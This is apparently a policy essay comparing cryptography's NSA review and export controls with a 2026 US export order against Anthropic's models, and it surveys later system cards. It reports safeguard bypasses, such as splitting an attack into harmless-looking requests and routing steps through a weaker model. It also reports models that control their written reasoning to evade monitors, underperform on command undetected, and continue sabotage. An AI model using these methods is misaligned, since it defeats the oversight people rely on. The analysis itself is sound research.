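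Adleman's refusal of NSA funding is direct evidence that fear of classification can prevent cooperation. He needed the money, and he explained his reasons for refusing at the time. His fear was reasonable, because officials can classify work that they pay for. But he wanted to publish his results, and he was able to refuse because he had another possible funder. His case shows that a researcher may decline to work with a security agency, but not that he will understate what he has found.

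The NSF funded Adleman in December 1980 on conditions described in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), written for the National Academies. Adleman had to tell the foundation immediately about any result that might need classification and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT already sent its cryptography results to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment, but it objected to a duty to wait for permission when the same conditions were proposed for a grant to Rivest. MIT and the NSF did not agree on different wording until September 1981.

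### Review before publication

Inman first tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research, similar to the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA's internal history describes the bill as "dead on arrival", since Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom. In a January 1979 speech, he proposed more limited restrictions, which should cover only a central core of information and which the government should have to justify in court, fully compensating anyone who lost money. He also invited researchers to help find a solution.

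The American Council on Education, which represents universities, responded by forming the Public Cryptography Study Group. The NSF funded the group, whose nine members included Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The members had no security clearances, so they agreed to assume for the sake of discussion that public research could endanger national security. As late as September 1980, nobody had given them the Justice Department's opinion that the existing restrictions were unconstitutional, so they were negotiating without knowing how weak the government's legal position might be.

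The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because it couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary and partly because it expected researchers to cooperate more willingly with a voluntary system. In January 1981 it approved a two-year trial of voluntary review. The NSA would say which topics interested it, and authors could send it their papers when they submitted them to journals. The agency would reply promptly and, as far as possible, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither the panel's advice to the NSA nor the NSA's requests to authors and journals were binding.

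Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for more control. He thought the agency should protect its advantage by staying ahead of other researchers. According to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, a panel of advisers to the NSF also called the review "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to make American researchers less able and willing to stay at the forefront.

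By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the review. The NSA saw a security problem in only two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome of both cases. Landau, writing about two years after the trial began, says that the NSA had reviewed 35 papers and suggested "minor changes" to two. The totals may differ because they cover different periods or ways of submitting papers, but both suggest that the agency rarely objected. Since researchers published fewer than 100 cryptography papers a year, a substantial share of authors must have taken part. Neither source counts the authors who declined to take part or the researchers who avoided the subject.

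The computing society ACM (1994) later found that some authors had withheld papers at the NSA's request, but that such requests were rare and there had been "no long-term chilling effects". ACM had encouraged its authors to submit papers for review, so it wasn't neutral, but it had no obvious reason to play down interference with their work. It described the review as still running in 1994, but Corrigan-Gibbs reports that it lasted a decade before it "fell apart", in Inman's words, as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

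The NSA may even have come to protect researchers from less expert officials. In January 1987 the US Army obtained a secrecy order on a method that Adi Shamir, another inventor of RSA, and two Israeli colleagues had developed for proving someone's identity without revealing the secret that proves it. The Army's reviewers apparently hadn't known that the inventors were foreign or that they had already presented the method in several countries. Shamir had to warn a conference committee that it was legally obliged to destroy its copies of their paper. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* reports that the NSA appears to have helped get the order lifted, although the agency wouldn't acknowledge any role.

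### Encryption as a munition

Following the NSA's advice about a paper was voluntary, but companies legally needed a licence to export encryption. The State Department controlled encryption as a munition and sent licence applications to the NSA for a technical evaluation before considering foreign policy. This affected few businesses at first, since exports of cryptographic devices were worth only $1.8 million in fiscal 1979, but by the 1990s ordinary office software and web browsers contained encryption. Officials had also applied the rules to academic work presented at open meetings inside the United States, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

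Officials limited the strength of exported encryption mainly by restricting key length. Someone who intercepts a message can try every possible key until one works, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. In the 1970s, the NSA had tried to shorten the key in the encryption standard IBM was designing for unclassified government data. The agency wanted 48 bits instead of 64, and it compromised with IBM on 56.

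The table shows how officials relaxed the limits. Exports to a few countries remained restricted throughout.

| Year | What a company could export without a licence for each sale |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys, after a quick review |
| 1996 | Products with 56-bit keys, if the company promised to build in a way for officials to recover the keys |
| 1998 | Products with 56-bit keys, after one review and without that promise |
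| 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after one review |

The export limits on key length lagged behind what attackers could do. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, recovered a 40-bit key in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In July 1998 a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had built for less than $250,000 found a 56-bit key in under three days. Foreign customers could see that American companies offered them weak protection and could look for another supplier.

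GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993) examined whether federal policy made it harder for companies to protect themselves from economic espionage. GAO concluded that the policy was hindering the use and export of US commercial encryption and might be hindering its development. Many companies made a weaker version for foreign customers, while others found it simpler to sell one weak version everywhere. Companies could not easily understate the strength of their encryption, because officials could check the length of a key. A limit on how well an AI model can break into software would be much harder to enforce, since a company could appear to comply by weakening its tests instead of its model.

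In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls. In January 2000 the Commerce Department replaced many individual licences with a single technical review, followed by sales reports. Anyone could post freely available encryption source code online after sending officials a copy or its web address. Developers could now tell the government about a program without asking permission to release it, so they had much less to lose by disclosing it.

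### Zimmermann, Bernstein and Junger

Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. It soon spread abroad, and in 1993 federal investigators began examining whether he had illegally exported a munition. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan back into a computer. The investigation worried Zimmermann for nearly three years but did not stop people abroad from getting PGP.

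In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission before publishing an encryption method. Officials told him he would need a licence, and when he asked about each item separately, they said that even his academic paper was a munition. They told him he could publish the paper, though not the source code, only after he sued in 1995. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a programmer who compared them could easily conclude that it was better not to ask for permission.

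A federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999, by two votes to one. It held that the rules gave officials too much discretion to stop scientists from publishing source code and didn't provide adequate court review. The full appeals court then withdrew the ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against his research.

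Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed book chapter containing such programs but needed a licence to post them online. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the new export rules were constitutional.

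These rulings give Larkfield more support for publishing its test results than for exporting its model. A system card is speech in the ordinary sense, whereas few people could learn how a model works by reading its weights. But neither case produced a final ruling on how far export controls can restrict publication, and a company that wanted one might have to delay its launch for years.

### Weak encryption that outlived the rules

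The export limits also left flaws that endangered Americans long after officials had relaxed the limits. Web servers had to communicate with both the browsers sold in the United States, which used strong encryption, and those sold abroad, which used weak encryption. Programmers therefore built in both kinds, and many never removed the weak one.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. When a browser requested strong encryption from a server, an attacker between them could change the request to one for export-grade encryption. A server that still supported export-grade encryption would send back a 512-bit RSA key, the longest the old rules had generally allowed. Because of a programming error, several popular browsers accepted this key even though they hadn't requested it. The attacker could compute the matching secret key within hours, using about $100 of rented computing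 power. Since many servers used the same key for long periods, the attacker could read or alter many people's connections.

Two months later, David Adrian and colleagues described a similar attack, Logjam, on the key-exchange method that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. After a week of preparatory calculations on one widely used 512-bit number, they could break an individual connection in about a minute. This was enough to compromise about 7 per cent of the million most popular websites. Programmers share the blame for both attacks because they had 15 years to remove the obsolete code. But the code existed because officials had insisted on weak encryption for foreigners, and nobody found a way to limit the weakness to foreign users.

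Inman later concluded that the harm to the NSA's eavesdropping was smaller than he had feared, because foreign governments took up strong encryption more slowly than he had expected. After spies stole parts of the design for the F-35 fighter, he worried more about weak protection at American companies. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he were making the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available.

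### Why researchers accepted review

Voluntary review worked partly because researchers risked little by taking part. Academics build their careers by publishing, so the NSA would have seen most of their papers within months anyway. Sending a paper early therefore did little to raise the chance of state control, and authors could ignore advice they disliked, so the system needed no penalties. An AI developer, by contrast, does not have to publish what it finds, and an official who learns about a dangerous capability may be able to stop the model's release.

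It also helped that the NSA asked for little and replied while journals were still considering the papers. According to Wallerstein, cryptography had only a few dozen active researchers, most of whom worked together, and the agency knew the subject well enough to recognise the rare paper that mattered. He warned that other sciences lacked these advantages. An AI model also takes much longer to review than a paper.

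The right to refuse was probably the most important feature, as MIT's objection to compulsory terms suggests. But refusal carried some risk, since Inman had warned that the NSA might seek legal powers if the talks failed. The NSA also worried that a "blockbuster" paper might reach the public before reviewers could stop it, and a voluntary system could not stop an author who was determined to publish. Export licensing, by contrast, gives officials the power to say no, and in 2026 the Commerce Department began to use that power on AI models.

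## The 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide because the Commerce Department had put them under export control. The company had been warning officials and the public for two months about the hacking ability of the technology behind them. Those warnings may have led to the order, but other events could also explain it. By June, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, Amazon had told officials about a weakness in one of the models, and Anthropic had reportedly refused to withdraw that model.

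### The Pentagon dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended these limits partly on the grounds that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably.

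On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree, threatening otherwise to label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March. The next morning, the under secretary who had written the case for it messaged Amodei about their draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

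Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, as Fortune (2026) reported, and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. The official case for the designation was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has it. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under another law. The court accepted that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That ruling still stood in mid-November.

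### From the Mythos warning to the executive order

On 7 April, while the lawsuit was under way, Anthropic publicly warned about Claude Mythos Preview and offered the model for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model.

The government first asked for more access to Anthropic's model. Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on 17 April, and news reports that Lin cites said the NSA and NASA had begun using the model. OpenAI was also trying to win over the same officials. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) describes an event where the company showed its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to about 50 people who defend federal computer systems.

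Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, reports that officials first considered export controls because they were concerned about a South Korean telecommunications company to which Anthropic had given access to Mythos. Anthropic withdrew the access, and the administration held off on the controls.

The White House's 2 June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the director of the NSA use a classified benchmark to decide which models the voluntary review covers. It also states that nothing in the section on reviews authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, traces that sentence to a fight inside the administration and the industry. The White House had cancelled an earlier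 signing ceremony hours before it was due, and the final order cut the government's early access to models from 90 days to 30.

Tillipman adds that officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Those agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, which the White House then chose not to publish. A developer outside the talks therefore can't read the standard or see how other companies' models performed against it.

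Anthropic and OpenAI praised the order. Amodei wanted the government to have more power than the order gave it. In an essay published days before the shutdown, he argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners and offered everyone Fable 5, which had safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and heard no objection.

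Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the next few days. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An official said the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. on Friday to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

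The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

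In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless requests, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, computing power for official tests, and prompt notice of serious weaknesses. It isn't clear which of these changes satisfied the Commerce Department. Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The word "approve" is odd because an executive order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any power to license models.

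OpenAI faced a milder form of state control the same month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI announced the limited release on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks later.

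### How an export rule reached a model on a server

The June order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send privately and which takes effect immediately. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the June letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in every country. The letter threatened criminal penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

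Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the Commerce Department had completed the interagency and public notice process that they said this section required.

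The other ground is a regulation for items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for that concern. But the regulation applies to particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require licences worldwide.

The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, except permanent residents, under the "deemed export" rule that would apply to Larkfield's foreign engineers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so Americans lost access to the models too.

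It is unclear whether anyone exports anything when a customer in Toronto sends a model a request and receives an answer. The model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and the customer sees only text. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 rule distinguished potential access to a technology from its release. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters doubted whether existing law covered it.

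The department has some arguments for its position. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein suggests that an answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use cyberattack tools. However, the letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers. The department could also point to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a large number of another model's answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way, so officials could defend the order by citing the company's own statements. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. People can do that with effort, but the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover handing over the running version.

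Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest example of controlled technology, though a rule limited to weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but not its ordinary customers. It might also have shut out some of the researchers who could fix the problem.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which left no order for a judge to block. Larkfield's lawyers would still have to guess whether a court would uphold a similar letter.

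### What officials took from Anthropic's warnings

Comparing how the government treated four sets of models helps distinguish the possible causes of the order. The percentages come from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Model | Evidence of hacking ability | Who could use it | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% on AISI's expert tasks | Selected organisations | Used it; considered export controls over one customer |
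| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% on the same tasks | The public | Nothing publicly reported |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the best model for finding and exploiting flaws | The public (Fable 5); selected partners (Mythos 5) | Imposed export controls for 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | About level with Mythos Preview on a test that OpenAI ran | Selected partners at first | Asked for the limited release |

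Officials used Anthropic's warnings to justify the restrictions. One told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set", and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued that the company could therefore hardly dismiss a way round the safeguards as minor.

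However, by 12 June officials had known about Mythos for more than nine weeks, during which they asked for access, used the model and let the launch of Fable 5 go ahead. If the warning alone had been enough, the order should have come in April, or at the public release if officials saw no need for one while Anthropic kept Mythos from the public. The warning probably did its damage more slowly, by leading officials to use "Mythos" as a measure of danger. A report about an unfamiliar model might not have reached the Commerce Secretary within a day.

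The AISI results give some support to the idea that reputation mattered as well as ability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the gap between the two models' scores was within the margin of error. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. The US government did not make OpenAI withdraw GPT-5.5, even though anyone could already use it and AISI had got past its safeguards, which OpenAI then updated.

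AISI tested Mythos Preview, but the Commerce Department restricted its successor, Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 is much more capable than Preview, officials may have had good reason to treat it differently from GPT-5.5. Even if Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 are equally capable, comparing them can't isolate the effect of Anthropic's warnings. OpenAI hadn't called GPT-5.5 too dangerous to release, but it also had no feud with the Pentagon, and nobody has reported that officials asked it to withdraw the model.

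### The report from Amazon

Amazon's report is the most likely trigger because officials received it on Thursday evening and the letter went out on Friday afternoon. Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of the report. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had a lot to lose from a false alarm.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave Congress a different account in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require it. Both accounts could be true if the report led officials to revisit tests they had run before the launch. The letter came less than a day after the report, which left little time for a new evaluation.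 Kessler said such assessments were CAISI's job, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Officials could agree and still think the safeguards too weak for this model.

Anthropic and the administration disagree most about how serious the weakness was. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find the same software flaws that the report described Fable 5 finding. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, said that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. Sacks replied to Anthropic that a bypass is serious by definition if it makes a cyberweapon usable.

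Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the flaws in the report were ordinary. It's weaker evidence about what else someone might have obtained from Fable 5 by the same method, because a test establishes only the minimum a model can do. Officials who had heard for two months how capable Mythos was had reason to worry about what else was possible. They haven't published any evidence that they found anything beyond those flaws.

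### Whether Anthropic refused

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or take the model down, and that Amodei declined. He said the administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and would lift it once Anthropic had dealt with the problem. Sacks no longer ran AI policy at the White House, and he said this account was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside the government. Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, and complained of a "lack of seriousness".

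Anthropic says that officials gave it a deadline without explaining the threat, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that the episode was a misunderstanding. It argued that withdrawing every model with such a weakness would stop nearly all new releases by the leading developers.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In both, officials asked Anthropic to take the model down before the letter arrived, and the model was still up more than four hours after the 1 p.m. call. They differ on whether the company had been told enough to make a sensible decision. The House members asked the Commerce Department that question, and also how much time had passed between its first complaint and the order.

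Two other cases fit the idea that refusal turned a request into an order. When officials objected to the South Korean customer, Anthropic dropped the customer and officials imposed no controls. When they asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, it agreed and no order followed. Three cases are too few to prove a pattern, particularly when the requests were so different. Dropping one customer or delaying a launch is a much smaller concession than recalling a product that, by Anthropic's count, was available to hundreds of millions of people.

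A fifth possibility, that concern about foreign access prompted the order, would make the refusal less important. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that the letter's stated reason was the risk that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. A Semafor source said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. That suspicion would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, when Amazon's report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic said that officials hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the Fable report.

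### Whether officials were punishing Anthropic

One reason to suspect a political motive is Lin's August ruling, which found that the same administration had retaliated against Anthropic three months before the order. Another is Hegseth's comment after the shutdown that every passing day proved that throwing Anthropic out of the Pentagon "was the right move". Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that nobody could easily tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a company that officials disliked.

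Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes and said the administration valued Anthropic's technology. Officials' actions between April and June partly support him, since several agencies were working with the company on Mythos while the Pentagon was fighting it in court. A government seeking revenge would also have had little reason to restore the models after 18 days. But hostility could have influenced the order without being its main purpose. Officials who already considered Anthropic arrogant may have been quicker to interpret its technical objections as defiance and less willing to give it another weekend.

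The restriction of GPT-5.6 suggests that hostility toward Anthropic does not fully explain the government's actions. Officials restricted OpenAI's model even though the company had agreed to supply the Pentagon just as Anthropic was losing its business there. A source told Axios that they did so because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials may have wanted to look even-handed after two weeks of criticism, but the same source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Anthropic.

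OpenAI's statements about the model matter more for the argument about warnings. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the most powerful version as OpenAI's most capable model yet for cybersecurity, competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking test while using about a third as much output. It also says the model did not reach the company's "Critical" level. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working attack on its own.

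OpenAI's public account of its model was therefore fairly reassuring, but it can't have caused the government's request to limit the release, because it came out a day after the news of that request. Officials had learned about the model from OpenAI's private previews. The case shows that a developer can face state control without announcing that its model is too dangerous for the public, and that a rating below the company's own top threshold is little protection. It doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had told officials less or refused their request.

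### What a developer could learn from June

Anthropic could have lost an enormous amount from state control. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it had filed to go public. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the offering would suffer if buyers thought the government could turn off Anthropic's models at will. Foreign customers had the same worry. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown as a reason not to depend on one supplier, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

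One person told Axios that the order had created a licensing system in practice, and that "Companies will not screw with the White House." Kessler made a similar point when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the review process. He evidently thought the order would encourage disclosure.

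He could be right. The earlier calculation for Larkfield assumed that state control costs the same however it comes about, but in June a negotiated delay cost much less than a sudden shutdown. Suppose that a warning always leads to a limited release that costs Larkfield $100 million, while a surprise shutdown would cost $600 million. Ignoring other benefits and penalties, understating the danger then saves money only if the chance of a shutdown is below one in six. Six companies called officials about Fable 5 within three days of its launch, so founders would be unwise to assume that nobody will notice a dangerous capability in a model on public sale. They could worry much less about discovery if they kept the model for internal use.

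This reasoning depends on officials saving the harsher response for companies that hide something. Anthropic had briefed them on Mythos in April and told them when Fable 5 would launch, but they still imposed the shutdown, apparently because Anthropic disagreed with them about a weakness and kept its model online. The cryptographers who sent their papers to the NSA had kept the right to refuse its requests, but a founder might reasonably conclude from Anthropic's case that a developer that warns the government must also be ready to do what officials ask next.

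## What AI developers have disclosed since the restrictions

In early September 2026, two months after officials lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a more powerful model. The system cards for these models mostly don't suggest that the June order frightened developers into disclosing less. Both companies reported stronger hacking ability than before and admitted to new problems that would not help sell the models. But the public got less information about government tests of the models, and outsiders cannot tell what else the companies left out.

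### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day it announced that it would withhold the model from the public. It published the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, three days before the order, and the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. In the table, "alignment risk" means the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions.

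| | April | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 244 pages | At least 316 pages | At least 210 pages |
| Main hacking tests that Anthropic ran | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | None | 4 | None |
| Anthropic's rating of alignment risk | Very low | Very low | Low |
| Delay between release and report | No public release | None | None |

The September card reports that Mythos 5.1 turned known Firefox crashes into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that the model was getting closer to the company's higher risk tier, which covers models that can run cyber operations entirely on their own. It also replaced one older test with a harder one because recent models scored too well for the results to be useful.

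Anthropic described outside attempts to bypass Fable 5.1's safeguards in some detail. Fear of the government should discourage this kind of disclosure most, since a report of a bypass probably triggered the June order. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours testing and reported 11 possible bypasses. In four cases, the testers produced a working attack after splitting the work into harmless-looking requests and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expected that weaker models could have done about as well alone, much as it had argued to officials in June.

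The company also rates bypasses by how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how much effort it takes and how easily others could find it. It says it has found no "critical" bypass of Fable 5.1 or the original Fable 5. Anthropic is therefore still publicly disagreeing with the officials who shut the model down. But because it applies its own scale, it has some room to call a serious bypass minor.

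Anthropic's warnings about biological and chemical weapons softened. In June it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that a determined state might well get hold of that version, for example by stealing the weights. The September summary has no comparably blunt warning, and the list of tests no longer includes a trial in which teams with different skills used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. There are innocent explanations for this. Biologists who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5, and Anthropic says it may skip expensive trials for models that don't advance the frontier of capabilities. An outsider can't tell whether the events of June also made it easier for Anthropic to leave out the trial.

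The missing AISI sections are harder to explain. The institute may not have tested the new model, or it may have reported its results privately. In June it had reported that Mythos 5 was more likely than earlier models to continue an attempt to sabotage research if someone else had written the first steps. Readers of the September card have to rely on Anthropic, its contractors and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

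On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Anthropic changed the alignment risk in the June card's summary from "low" to "very low". It listed the change publicly and explained that it was correcting the summary to match the detailed section, though the timing may look suspicious. In August it raised the rating to "low" after disclosing that its models had misbehaved during hacking tests. It had become less certain but thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", so it could have left the rating alone if its main aim had been to reassure officials.

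### OpenAI's Critical rating

In June OpenAI had stressed that GPT-5.6 did not reach "Critical", the top level on its own scale for hacking ability. But while GPT-6 Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that the model had done well enough in early tests that it could not rule out a Critical rating. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

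OpenAI then published an update on its preparations and the remaining risks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed the model's rating on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) stated it in the opening paragraph. The confirmation came ten weeks after news broke that officials had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, a model it had rated less dangerous. OpenAI announced the worse rating before it had to, which suggests that it had not learned to avoid attention.

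The rating also restricted OpenAI's work for reasons unrelated to the government. The company's own policy required stronger safeguards, even for internal use, and it paused work that did not meet them. OpenAI still released Astra broadly, so a public warning of the most serious kind did not keep the model off the market. The release does not show what officials asked for in private.

OpenAI also disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6. Monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and Astra is better at controlling what it writes there. When testers told it to do badly on a test without getting caught, it succeeded. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the company's most capable models at controlling their written reasoning and completing hidden side tasks. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

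The earlier analysis of Larkfield's incentives suggested that companies would be most tempted to understate abilities like these, because they have no sales value. Both companies reported them anyway, which is probably the best evidence in the cards against a general chilling effect. That evidence is weaker because no official is known to have restricted a model for being hard to monitor, so the admission may have seemed safe. These abilities also mean that a future developer could unknowingly understate what its model can do, if the model held back during testing.

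Two other changes could have hidden a chilling effect. First, legal duties may have kept up reporting that would otherwise have fallen. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on 2 August. Second, the models improved. Suppose Larkfield's next model can break into thirty-six of the forty programs, but the company reports only thirty in its system card. Larkfield would seem more open than it did in its last card, which reported twenty-six, even though it had started to hide results.

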